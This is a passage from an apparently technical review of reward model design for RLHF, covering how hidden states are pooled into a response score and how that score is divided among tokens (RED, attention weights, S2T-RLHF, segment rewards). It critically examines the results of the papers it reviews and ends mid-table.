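Averaging made the score depend less on style for the two Qwen models, but not for Phi. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 34.8% to 43.6% on hard comparisons and fell from 93.1% to 86.0% on easy ones. Even 43.6% is below the 50% that guessing would give, so an elaborate style still outweighed correctness in most hard comparisons.

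The domain results give limited support to the idea behind the router. Averaging helped on safety with both Qwen models, as Miao and colleagues expected, but with Phi it hurt most on safety. In mathematics, the last token was clearly better only with Phi.

AdaJudge has the highest total in every row of the first table, but it is less accurate than the fixed rules in some categories. With Phi, its accuracy on hard comparisons is 21.1%, compared with 34.7% for the last token, so its higher total comes with a stronger bias towards elaborate answers. With Qwen3-4B, its accuracy on code is 61.6%, about six points below both fixed rules.

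### Pooling or extra layers

AdaJudge also changes the hidden states before pooling them. It adds two or three small transformer blocks on top of the base model and mixes their outputs, with mixing weights that depend on the input. The added blocks could improve accuracy whatever the pooling rule. Combining the main results for Qwen3-4B with two ablations allows a partial separation:

| Added blocks | Pooling | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
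| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Last token | 67.6 | 35.0 | 62.3 |
| No | Mean | 69.4 | 41.4 | 64.0 |
| No | Three branches with router | 69.8 | 39.6 | 62.6 |
| Yes | Mean | 67.4 | 34.8 | 64.3 |
| Yes | Attention pooling | 69.5 | 38.7 | 65.1 |
| Yes | Three branches with router | 70.8 | 43.7 | 66.0 |

Without the added blocks, the three branches and router score 0.4 points higher than a plain mean on RM-Bench and 1.4 points lower on JudgeBench. Learned pooling alone therefore has no clear advantage over the mean, the simplest alternative to using the last token. With the added blocks, attention pooling beats the mean by 2.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.8 on JudgeBench, and the full mixture adds another 1.3 and 0.9 points, respectively.

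The effects of the blocks and the pooling depend on each other. Adding the blocks to the three-branch model raises JudgeBench accuracy by 3.4 points, but adding them to mean pooling lowers RM-Bench accuracy by 2.0 points. One possible reason for the drop is that the two means cover different positions. The mean in the main comparison covers all tokens except padding, including the prompt, whereas AdaJudge's own mean branch covers only the response. If the ablation used that branch, the two mean-pooling rows differ in more than the added blocks.

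The experiments don't include attention pooling applied directly to the base model's hidden states, which is probably the version a developer would try first. It is also unclear whether the added blocks keep the causal mask. Without it, every hidden state can draw on the whole response before pooling, so averaging these states differs from averaging causal ones.

The learned parts also make training slower. Training the last-token version of Qwen3-4B took 5.4 hours on one GPU, the version with only the new pooling took 6.9, and the full model took 8.1 hours.

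### Weighting sentences instead of tokens

Weighting sentences instead of tokens leaves far fewer weights to learn, and a sentence has a clearer meaning. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Wenjie Qiu, Yi-Chen Li and colleagues (2025) split each response into sentences with a separate segmentation model and insert a special marker after each sentence. Their reward model produces a position score at each marker.

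A sentence's reward is its increment, the change in score since the end of the previous sentence. With vₖ as the score after sentence k and v₀ as the score at the end of the prompt, the response score is

R = w₁(v₁ − v₀) + w₂(v₂ − v₁) + … + wₙ(vₙ − vₙ₋₁).

The weights come from a softmax, as in attention pooling, but an added head computes a query vector from the final hidden state to replace the fixed vector a. A second added head computes a key vector at the end of each sentence, and the dot product of the query and key is that sentence's relevance score. A sentence gets a high weight when the heads have learned to treat the text up to its end as similar to the complete response. The Bradley–Terry loss on R trains everything together, so the method needs no sentence labels.

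In the following invented response, the last sentence undoes much of the good work of the first two:

| | End of prompt | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position score | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Sentence reward | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Weight | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weighted reward | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.9 |

The response score is −0.5. If every sentence instead had the same weight w, the intermediate scores would cancel, as they do for any sum of increments, and leave

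R = w · (vₙ − v₀) = w · (1.0 − 0.5).

The shared v₀ drops out of the loss, which leaves the final-position rule. Therefore, only the unequal weights make this model's response score different from a conventional one.

That argument requires w to be the same for both responses. An average over n sentences uses w = 1/n, so w differs when the responses have different numbers of sentences. Suppose the score rises by 3 over a response of two sentences and by 4 over a response of four. The averages are 1.5 and 1.0, so the shorter response ranks higher, although the longer one has the higher final score. Averaged differences are therefore equivalent to a conventional model only when the responses have the same number of sentences. Wenjie Qiu and colleagues treat the two as equivalent without this restriction, and leave averaged differences out of one ablation for that reason.

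With unequal weights, the intermediate scores no longer cancel, and the score after sentence k has a net weight of wₖ − wₖ₊₁. In the example, the score after sentence 2 has a net weight of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If that score rose from 2.5 to 3.5 and nothing else changed, the response score would fall from −0.5 to −0.9. The position scores in such a model are therefore not forecasts of the response score.

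When both models were trained from Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with the same settings, the sentence-level model's average accuracy on RewardBench was 2.7 points higher than the conventional model's. The lead was largest on reasoning, at more than 4 points. The comparison tests the sentence markers, the differences and the learned weights together.

Wenjie Qiu and colleagues tested the effects of differences and learned weights by training policies with several versions of the reward model and comparing their answers on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The policy from the version with neither part won 40.1% of comparisons against the full method's policy, while a conventional reward model's policy won 44.0%. They conclude that both parts are needed, but the 3.9-point gap between these two results could be chance on a test of this size.

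A second set of runs, without the sentence markers, gives less support to the weights. It shows how often each policy beat one trained with a conventional reward model, before and after a correction for length:

| Sentence reward | Weights | Win rate (%) | Length-corrected win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position score | Equal | 57.6 | 49.8 |
| Position score | Learned | 52.7 | 49.8 |
| Difference | Learned | 54.9 | 52.2 |

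Replacing equal weights with learned ones lowered the win rate by 5.0 points and left the length-corrected rate unchanged. Switching from position scores to differences raised both rates by more than 2 points. The sentence markers seem to matter about as much, because the policy from the full method without markers won only 46.0% of comparisons against the one with them. The 2.7-point gain on RewardBench is therefore evidence for the full method as a whole, and the learned weights may contribute little to it.

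### What the final position can already do

One reason to expect little from learned pooling is that the final position already computes a softmax-weighted sum over the earlier positions in every transformer layer. It uses many attention heads, and its query depends on the text, whereas attention pooling uses one fixed vector a. If an early mistake matters, those layers can learn to carry information about it to the final hidden state.

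Pooling uses every position's top-layer state, while the final position's last attention step uses the other positions' outputs from the layer below. Pooling therefore amounts to one more step of attention. With a linear head, it also lets the model score each passage where it occurs and average the scores, so no single hidden state has to hold all of them. But the head still receives one vector, the same size as it would without pooling.

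If the objection is right, the choice of pooling should matter a great deal when the language model is frozen, because training then can't change its final hidden state, which contains what helps to predict the next token. The choice should matter much less when training can adapt the whole network. Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) tested the frozen case in *Pool Me Wisely*, training only the pooling and output layers for several tasks that don't involve preferences. The table gives accuracy in percent, where a next-token prediction counts as correct if the true token is among the top ten. One of their learned methods gives each position its own learned weight, regardless of which token is there. The other is a form of attention pooling that uses a learned set of vectors instead of the single vector a.

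| Task | Frozen model | Last token | Mean | Weight per place | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification, Banking | Mistral-7B | 74.8 | 88.2 | 89.3 | 73.4 |
| Classification, Banking | Llama3-8B | 45.1 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| Classification, Tweet | Mistral-7B | 56.7 | 67.2 | 67.3 | 46.6 |
| Classification, Tweet | Llama3-8B | 60.4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 55.9 |
| Next token, Tiny Stories | Mistral-7B | 89.9 | 61.0 | 89.2 | 14.2 |
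| Next token, Tiny Stories | Llama3-8B | 90.6 | 56.0 | 87.4 | 11.1 |

On classification, the mean scores 7 to 42 points higher than the last token. On next-token prediction, which the models learned in pretraining, the last token scores higher by about as much. The learned weights for each position came close to the better of these two rules in every case. With Mistral, they were nearly uniform for classification and concentrated on the last token for next-token prediction. Attention pooling did well with the small GPT-2 models but was unreliable with these larger ones. Its accuracy on Banking with Llama had a standard deviation of 34 points.

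Reward models with a trained backbone show much smaller gaps. In AdaJudge's controlled comparison, the mean and the last token differed by at most 3.3 points on RM-Bench. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for images and video that takes several candidate responses in one sequence and scores each from its own last token. It averaged 64.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 64.6% for a version with mean pooling. Changing the activation function in the head moved the average by up to 4.3 points.

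Yinuo Yang and colleagues also tried combining the hidden states at the first and last tokens of each response. Concatenating them gave 63.4% accuracy, adding them 63.3%, and subtracting one from the other 62.7%. Nearly all of the loss from subtraction came from the two benchmarks that require picking the best of four responses, where accuracy fell from 52.5% to 45.8% and from 47.1% to 42.0%. When a sequence contains several candidates, the first token of a later response carries information about the earlier ones, and subtraction may remove some of the information needed to compare them. All of these versions use fixed weights, so the ablation supports using the last token over other fixed choices but doesn't test it against learned weights.

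Together, these results favour the objection when the whole network is trained. The remaining evidence for learned pooling is AdaJudge's lead of 1.4 to 3.8 points over the better fixed rule on RM-Bench, and for Qwen3-4B most of that lead disappears without the added blocks. The case for learned pooling is stronger when the language model is frozen, as it was for Deng and colleagues' probes. In that setting, the mean is a sensible first alternative to the last token, provided the head is trained on the mean. Attention pooling needs several training runs to check that it is stable.

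Ennadir and colleagues also derive upper limits on how far the pooled vector can move when the input changes slightly. For n positions, the limits are proportional to 1/√n for a mean, 1 for the last token and √n for a sum. With 400 positions, the limit for a mean is therefore one-twentieth of the limit for the last token. In each case, the factor is the length of the vector of weights, √(β₁² + … + βₙ²), which lies between 1/√n and 1 for any positive weights that add up to one. In the three-position example it is 0.71, between 0.58 for the mean and 1 for the last token. This calculation leaves out some sensitivity, because attention weights also change with the input. Lower sensitivity to small changes may also reduce the effect of a wrong digit as much as that of a harmless synonym.

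### Reading the weights as explanations

Several properties of these models make it unsafe to present the learned weights to a user or an auditor as the reason for a score, even though a weight appears to measure how much its token mattered.

A mistake may cause a high weight at a full stop twenty tokens later, if the network summarised the mistake there. Training does not reward keeping information about a mistake at the tokens where it occurs.

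The loss doesn't determine a unique set of weights either. In the three-position example, positions 1 and 3 both score 1.5. Moving all of position 3's weight to position 1 leaves the response score at −0.496, but the last token would then look irrelevant in a display of the weights. The products β · s are more informative than the weights because they add up to the response score, but they exist only for a linear head, not for AdaJudge's multi-layer heads.

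A router's weights can be a misleading guide to how well each kind of pooling works alone. In AdaJudge, Miao and colleagues averaged the router's weights by domain for the Qwen3-4B model. Attention pooling got more weight on mathematics and code, the mean got more on safety, and the last token got little everywhere. They infer that the last token adds little once the other branches are available. But they also tested each kind of pooling alone on RM-Bench's safety prompts, with the same base model and added blocks. The last token reached 84.7% and attention pooling 81.4%, while the mean, towards which the router shifts weight on safety, scored lowest at 77.0%.

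Differences in scale could explain this. If one branch's scores range over 10 points and another's over 1, a weight of 0.1 on the first has more effect than a weight of 0.6 on the second. The training loss also penalizes the router for putting too much weight on one branch. For Qwen3-4B, the penalty starts when the weights are about as concentrated as a 74%, 21% and 5% split, so some of the spread may come from the penalty rather than the evidence in the response.

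Sentence rewards are easier to interpret because each one is the change in score over a whole sentence. In an example from Wenjie Qiu and colleagues, advice to a struggling student gets high rewards for two practical suggestions and a low one for a complaint about dull school routines. This is only one example. The weights also multiply the rewards, so a sentence with a large negative reward can have almost no effect on the response score if its weight is near zero.

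To find out whether a passage affected the score, an auditor has to change the passage and rerun the reward model. Setting a position's weight to zero is not enough, because later hidden states may already contain information from that position. In the three-position example, removing position 2 from the pooling raises the score to 1.5, but rewriting the second token would also change the hidden state at position 3.

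## Turning the response score into a training signal for the policy

Best-of-n selection uses only the response score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of every token the policy writes, so the developer must also decide which tokens receive the score as their reward. The standard choice is the last token, but several newer methods divide the score among all the tokens.

### The score at the last token

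In ordinary PPO, every token gets a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the last token also gets the response score R:

rₜ = −β · log[π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ)] for t < m

rₘ = R − β · log[π(yₘ) / π₀(yₘ)].

Developers call this a KL penalty because the log-ratio, averaged over text the policy generates, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The log-ratio can be negative at a single token, in which case the penalty increases the reward.

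In an invented example, the policy answers a question about Italy's capital with "It is Rome", the response score is 2.0, and β is 0.1. The return at a token is the reward at that token plus all later rewards.

| Token | Log-ratio | KL part | Score part | Reward | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 1.86 |
| is | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | 1.91 |
| Rome | 1.0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 1.92 |
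| end token | −0.2 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 2.02 | 2.02 |

The return at the first token is 1.86, which is the score of 2.0 minus 0.1 times the sum of the log-ratios (1.4). This is also the value of the RLHF objective for this response. The score adds 2.0 to the return at every token, so "It" gets as much credit for the right answer as "Rome".

These returns are not discounted. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the first token of a 300-token response would receive only 5% of the score, so RLHF code typically sets γ at or very near 1.

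The code uses the end token's index both to read the score and to place it. If the code places the score on a padding token that PPO ignores, the policy receives only the KL penalties, so training pulls it back towards the starting model.

### Why a single late reward is noisy

Credit assignment means working out which actions led to a result. Suppose each of 100 tokens independently adds 0.1 to the score or subtracts 0.1. The score then has a standard deviation of 1, while the choice at any one token changes it by 0.2. Estimating that difference with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 200 responses with each choice, or about 800 if responses had 400 tokens. If training received each token's reward separately, one response with each choice would be enough.

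PPO reduces this noise with its value model. If Vₜ is the model's forecast after token t, the surprise at that token is

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁,

with a forecast of zero once the response has ended. The token's advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, is δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ and so on. (This is the undiscounted form.) A λ of 1 relies on the actual outcome, and a λ of 0 relies on the next forecast.

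A common λ of 0.95 makes the last-token reward especially weak early in training. If the value model's forecasts are all still zero, the first of 100 tokens receives 0.95⁹⁹ of the final score, or 0.6%. Dividing the score equally among the tokens would give it 20%, or 32 times as much, because it would also be credited with later tokens' shares, discounted by λ. An equal division can therefore speed up learning until the value model has caught up, even though it carries no information about which tokens mattered.

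*S2T-RLHF* (Wei Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems with a single late reward: it pushes most tokens in the same direction, its noise is greatest at early tokens, and longer responses produce larger updates. The paper's formula doesn't support the second claim, because it multiplies the score's variance by a power of γ that is never larger for early tokens than for late ones. Early advantages are noisier, but this is because more of the response is still unwritten, so even a perfect forecast leaves more uncertainty.

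### Increments as token rewards

An anonymous submission to a machine learning journal, *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, proposes using the reward model's increments. The method, called RED, gives token t the reward

sₜ − sₜ₋₁,

where s₀ is the score at the end of the prompt. It uses an ordinary reward model and needs no further training. In the example, suppose s₀ is 0.5:

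| Token | Position score | Increment | Reward with KL part | Return | Standard return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.35 | 1.36 | 1.86 |
| is | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.31 | 1.71 | 1.91 |
| Rome | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.60 | 2.02 | 1.92 |
| end token | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 2.02 |

The increments add up to R − s₀, or 1.5, rather than R, but this difference doesn't change the order of responses to the same prompt. RED can also mix the two placements by giving each token c times its increment and the last token an additional (1 − c) · R, for a total of R − c · s₀. Code that computes increments along a whole padded row should set them to zero after the end token, or the total will include meaningless scores from the padding.

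At each token, the return is the standard return minus the score of the text before that token. Those scores are 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 1.6. "Rome" and "Milan" would both follow the same text, "It is", so their returns shift by the same amount and the difference between them doesn't change.

### When spreading leaves the best policy unchanged

RED is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Shaping adds an extra reward at each step:

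F = γ · Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before it).

The potential Φ can be any function of the text so far. Over a whole response, the discounted extra rewards sum to γᵐ · Φ(finished response) − Φ(prompt). If Φ is zero for every finished response, this sum is just −Φ(prompt), which doesn't depend on the policy. The extra rewards then don't change the best policy, with or without a KL penalty.

RED satisfies the terminal condition when the last token's increment replaces the usual reward, R. Its potential is the position score for unfinished text and zero for finished text, so the last reward is R + 0 − sₘ₋₁. If a developer keeps R and also adds all the increments, the policy's total reward is 2R − s₀. Doubling R halves the relative weight of the KL penalty, which changes the best policy under the combined objective.

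Plain increments also require γ = 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, s₀ is 0, and one response has position scores of 1 and 1, while another has 0 and 1. With the score at the last token, both get a discounted total of 0.9. With plain increments, the first gets 1 and the second 0.9, so the policy is rewarded for reaching a high score early. This incentive disappears if the reward is γsₜ − sₜ₋₁ for every token but the last and R − sₘ₋₁ for the last.

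Responses that stop at the token limit also need care. Suppose the code assigns a score of −1 to any response without an end token, and a cut-off response has a position score of 3 at its last token. If the code adds −1 to the sum of the increments, the total reward is 2 − s₀. To get the intended total of −1 − s₀, it has to replace the last token's increment with −1 − sₘ₋₁.

The theorem does not cover how fast training reaches the best policy. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback* proves that shaping leaves exact advantages unchanged, so RED can affect training only when the value model's forecasts are wrong. Substituting the increments into the formula for δₜ shows that RED with forecasts V produces exactly the same advantages as ordinary PPO with forecasts V + s. In effect, RED adds the reward model's position scores to the value model's forecasts. If a developer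 has already initialized the value model from the reward model, those scores count twice at first.

### RED's gains and the quality of early scores

Under this reading, RED should help when the scores at each position predict the final score well. But RED uses conventionally trained reward models, and Nikulkov found that such a model's scores halfway through a response rank pairs of responses little better than chance.

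The reported gains are still large. The numbers below are each policy's average score for its answers to questions from the Nectar dataset, computed with the reward model used in training.

| Training | LLaMA 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | −1.85 | 2.51 |
| PPO, score at the last token | 1.46 | 3.97 |
| PPO, attention weights | −0.43 | 2.48 |
| PPO, RED | 3.48 | 5.63 |

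RED's advantage is smaller in GPT-4's direct comparisons. GPT-4 chose RED's answers over ordinary PPO's by 33.0% to 19.5% for LLaMA and 41.0% to 29.0% for Llama 3, with ties making up the rest. On Reddit summaries, the margins for the same two models were 51.5% to 43.5% and 51.5% to 46.0%. The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 prompts per test. With so few prompts, the leads on summaries could be due to chance. The published reward scores for Llama 3 on summaries can't be used to check this, because they are identical to those for Nectar and are probably a copying error.

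Policies trained with RED also moved further from the starting model than those trained with ordinary PPO, so some of the higher reward may come from larger updates, which longer training or a weaker KL penalty could also produce. In a test with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, RED improved most PPO results. With RLOO, an algorithm without a value model, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe responses from 44.2% to 37.0%.

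The RLOO results are puzzling. RLOO normally treats a response as one action and compares its total reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. The prompt score s₀ cancels in that comparison, so RED should change nothing. Either the implementation used a separate return for each token, or the differences between RLOO with and without RED come from other variation between runs. The score for RLOO without RED on Nectar is −0.08 in the main results and −0.79 in an appendix.

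A noise test suggests why RED might work with poor early scores. The experimenters added random noise to each token's reward, with the same standard deviation as the rewards, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total fixed. Training still earned more reward than it did with the whole score at the last token, so precise credit for individual tokens can't be essential to the gain. The small λ-weight of late rewards may explain the gain instead, since RED's experiments used a λ of 0.95.

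People who inspected the token rewards judged 97% of the sequences "reasonable", but the questionnaire included no shuffled or random rewards for comparison. A better test would be to train with RED's increments shuffled among the tokens of each response. If training worked as well, the benefit would come from having early rewards, regardless of which tokens receive them. Running RED with a temporally coherent reward model, whose early scores are forecasts of the final score, would test whether the placement of the rewards matters instead.

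### Attention weights

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score according to the reward model's attention. They take the final token's attention weights in the last layer, average them over the attention heads, and rescale them so that the weights α on the response tokens add up to one. Token t then receives

b · αₜ · R,

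and the last token receives an additional (1 − b) · R, where b lies between 0 and 1. The total is R for any b. An earlier version in the same paper adds αₜ · R to each token without reducing the reward at the end, which makes the total 2R.

With b = 1 and attention weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the tokens in the Rome example receive 0.2, 0.2, 1.2 and 0.4. Unlike increments, these rewards all have the same sign, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Mistakes in a good response therefore earn positive rewards, and correct parts of a bad response earn negative ones. The sign of a Bradley–Terry score is also partly arbitrary. If the reward model scored every response 3 points lower, R would be −1 and "Rome" would receive −0.6, the largest penalty in the response.

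Chan and colleagues argue that their method is potential-based shaping, but the potential they use depends on the finished response. The attention on an early token, and the score it multiplies, can change with the words that follow. Keeping the total fixed does preserve the best policy in principle. PPO, however, judges a token by the rewards from that token onwards, and this can lead it to the wrong choice. Suppose the policy has written one token and can finish in two ways:

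| Second token | Response score | Attention on first token | Attention on second token | Reward at second token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

P produces the better response, but PPO with b = 1 favours Q at the second token. Choosing P also raises the first token's reward from 0.12 to 0.80, but PPO doesn't count that increase when it updates the second token. Increments avoid this problem because each one depends only on text the policy has already written.

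In the original experiments, attention weights worked better than the last-token reward or dividing the reward equally. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task and policy | Last token | Equal shares | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Reddit summaries, GPT-J 6B | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
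| Single-turn dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

In dialogue, dividing the reward equally among tokens achieved 86% of the gain from dividing it by attention, without using any information about individual tokens. When Chan and colleagues required film reviews to be 140–160 tokens long, training with the last-token reward often failed, while training with any of the divided rewards, including equal shares, remained stable. On AlpacaEval prompts, an automatic judge preferred the dialogue policy trained with attention-based rewards to the one trained with the last-token reward 69.3% of the time, but they report no such comparison with equal shares.

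The RED experiments had the opposite result on Nectar, where attention weights did worse than ordinary PPO with both policies. The two sets of experiments used different models, data and training settings, so attention weights could help or hurt with an untested reward model.

Other methods try to measure contributions more directly. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trains a separate transformer to predict the final reward, then keeps the attention on one token at a time and sets the rest to zero. The output is the token's value multiplied by its attention weight, so it can be negative. According to the paper, though, potential-based methods have stronger guarantees.

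*SCAR* (2025) criticises attention as a heuristic stand-in for importance and uses Shapley values instead. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding that segment, taken over every order in which the segments could be added. Suppose an empty response scores 0, segment A alone scores 1, segment B alone scores 0, and both together score 2. A adds 1 if it is added first and 2 if second, so it receives 1.5. B adds 0 if first and 1 if second, so it receives 0.5. The shares add up to the full score of 2, but computing them requires scoring texts with missing segments, which may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

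### Sentences first, then tokens

Wei Chen and colleagues argue that token-level division can amplify noise in the reward model, because people judge claims and sentences rather than word fragments. Their method, S2T-RLHF, first gives each sentence a share ωₛ of the score and then gives each token a share cₛ,ₜ of its sentence's reward:

reward of token t in sentence s = R · ωₛ · cₛ,ₜ.

Each set of shares adds up to one, so the total is R. To find a sentence's share, the method deletes one word at a time, up to three times per sentence, and records how the score and the sentence's embedding (a vector representing its meaning) change. A regression turns these changes into an influence vector vₛ. The vectors are then combined into shares by a procedure based on Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing a fixed sum among several parties. A small network trained alongside the policy produces the token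 shares.

When the influence vectors point in unrelated directions, the bargaining equations give each sentence a share proportional to the length of its vector. Lengths of 3 and 1 give shares of 0.75 and 0.25. But reversing the sign of every change in the score reverses the vector without changing its length. The shares therefore measure how sensitive the score is to each sentence, and a sentence whose words lower the score can get the same share as one whose words raise it.

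In practice, the code uses the shares to adjust the advantage A of the whole response:

Aₜ = A · [(1 − λₛ) + λₛ · clip(wₜ / w̄)],

where wₜ = ωₛ · cₛ,ₜ, w̄ is the average of these weights over the response, clip limits the ratio to a fixed range, and λₛ sets the strength of the adjustment. (It has nothing to do with PPO's λ.) Suppose four tokens have weights of 0.525, 0.175, 0.15 and 0.15. With A = 1, λₛ = 0.5 and a range of 0.5 to 1.5, their advantages are 1.25, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.80. The average is 0.925, so clipping means the practical version no longer preserves the total exactly. For any range of positive ratios, all the tokens still move in the same direction.

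This version does avoid the wrong choice in the P and Q example. P's response scores above the average of the two and Q's scores below it, so training raises P's probability and lowers Q's for any positive token weights.

Wei Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy on the HH data with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives wins and losses for S2T-RLHF against other methods and two reduced versions of itself. Some of the win percentages are 100% minus losses and ties.

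| Opponent | GPT-4o-mini: wins | GPT-4o-mini: losses | 7B reward model: wins | 7B reward model: losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.0 | 36.5 | 51.1 | 39.5 |
| Attention weights | 51.5 | 38.0 | 48.7 | 43.8 |
| SCAR | 48.1 | 43.1 | 45.8 | 44.1 |
| Sentence shares only | 54.5 | 35.4 | 49.5 | 44.6 |
| Token shares only | 48.6 | 41.6 | 52.2 | 43.5 |

The lead over ordinary RLHF is clear with both judges, but the lead over SCAR nearly disappears with the second judge. Under GPT-4o-mini, sentence shares alone did no better against the full method than ordinary RLHF did. The argument for sentences depends more on training stability. In the first 1,000 training steps, PPO's objective changed from one step to the next by an average of 0.0113 for ordinary RLHF, 0.0062 for token shares, 0.0013 for sentence shares and 0.0010 for the full method. By steps 5,000 to 6,000, the range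 across the four methods had narrowed to 0.0072–0.0111, and ordinary RLHF had drifted least from the starting model. The reported spreads are larger than these average changes, so three training runs are weak evidence for the ranking.

### Rewards for segments of text

All these methods divide a score from an existing reward model, whereas Yin and colleagues use the segment-scoring reward model described earlier. A new segment begins wherever the starting model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, exceeds 1.75. Segments can run to about 20 tokens. During PPO, each token receives an equal fraction of its segment's score. Copying the full score to every token would multiply the segment's total by its length, so a long segment would count more than a short one with the same score.

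The table compares policies trained from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini, with AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates corrected for length.

| Reward model and placement | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Answer length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 18.9 | 25.1 | 1,473 |
| One score for the response | 27.1 | 31.3 | 2,164 |
| A score for each sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 | 2,626 |
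| A score for each token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 1,940 |
| A score for each segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
| Conventional model applied to segments | 14.4 | 11.1 | 691 |

Segment scores did best on both tests. They also did best with the two other starting models, reaching 26.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Phi-3.1-mini and 25.1 with Llama 3 8B. Token scores reached 22.5 and 23.8, and whole-response scores 19.4 and 21.2. Token scores did better than whole-response scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 with all three starting models, but with Phi-3-mini they did 4.1 points worse on Arena-Hard. Most of these comparisons change both the reward model and where the rewards are placed. The exception is the run described earlier, in which the policy received the segment model's mean score as a single reward. That policy reached 27.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0, so delivering the scores segment by segment, and summing them, added 3.9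 points.

The result in the last row may not count against RED, although that method also uses a conventional reward model at intermediate positions. Yin and colleagues describe using the model to assign a reward to each segment, whereas RED uses the change in score. If they used the scores themselves, the total reward would have included scores at positions that the loss never trained. A sum of mostly negative scores would favour short answers, and the answers did shrink to less than half their original length. Changes in score from the same reward model would have added up to the final score.

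### A reward model trained on a mean and a policy rewarded with a sum

Yin and colleagues train the reward model on a mean but train the policy to maximise a sum. Without further correction, these rules can rank responses differently. Suppose response A has four segments that score 0.8 each and response B has eight that score 0.5 each:

| | Mean | Sum | Sum after subtracting 0.7 from every score |
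| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, four segments | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| B, eight segments | 0.50 | 4.0 | −1.6 |
| A plus a filler segment scoring 0.1 | 0.66 | 3.3 | −0.2 |

The reward model predicts that people prefer A to B, but the policy receives a higher reward for B. The policy can also raise A's reward by adding filler, unless the extra KL penalty exceeds 0.1. With the β of 0.01 that Yin and colleagues use, the filler's log-ratios would have to total more than 10 for the penalty to exceed that amount.

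The last column shows that the same reward model can just as easily push the policy towards short answers. Training the reward model on a mean does not set the zero point of its per-token scores, but the sum used to train the policy depends on that zero point.

To limit this problem, Yin and colleagues normalise each segment's score according to its relative position p in the response, which is 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. They fit the mean and standard deviation of the scores as functions of log(p), then subtract the mean from each score and divide by the standard deviation. A segment of average quality scores about zero, so the policy gains nothing by adding more of them. Without normalisation, AlpacaEval 2.0 performance fell from 31.1 to 19.6 and answers grew from 2,257 to 2,446 characters.

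Normalisation doesn't completely remove the incentive to write longer responses. Once training has raised a typical segment's score to half a standard deviation above average, the scores of eight such segments add up to 4 and those of sixteen add up to 8. In the three main comparisons, the segment-trained policies wrote responses 2% to 16% longer than those trained with one score per response, so any remaining effect on length was modest.

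Dividing each segment's score by the number of segments makes the total equal the mean, but PPO can still favour filler. After A's four segments, another segment scoring 0.1 would add a reward of 0.1/5 = 0.02, while stopping would add nothing. The extra segment would also lower the first four segments' rewards, but PPO doesn't count that fall when evaluating the decision to continue, just as it didn't count the change in the first token's reward in the attention example.

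A developer can avoid this by rewarding each segment with the change in the running mean. The filler then earns 0.66 − 0.80 = −0.14, and the response's rewards add up to its mean score. With γ = 1, the same approach works for any aggregation rule that the code can apply to unfinished text. Each segment's reward is the rule's value after that segment minus its value before. If the rule is a minimum, a segment gets a negative reward only if it scores lower than everything before it.

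## Choosing a rule and testing what it rewards

Before training, a developer can narrow the choice of aggregation rule by working out where in a response the decisive evidence appears, how the score will be used, and whether unfinished text needs a score.

If a response is judged by its final answer, as in many mathematics problems, it is natural to read the score at the final position or the last step. An unsafe sentence can appear anywhere in a response, which is a reason to score each sentence separately and take the minimum. Tone and style run through the whole text, so a mean suits them.

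The choice of rule depends on how the score will be used, because a policy in reinforcement learning can learn to exploit the rule. Comparing responses to different prompts requires labels with an absolute meaning, such as "this step is correct", because no aggregation rule removes a prompt's arbitrary offset. Scores for unfinished text need their own training targets, whichever rule produces the final score.

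| Rule | What it favours | Characteristic failure | Suitable use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
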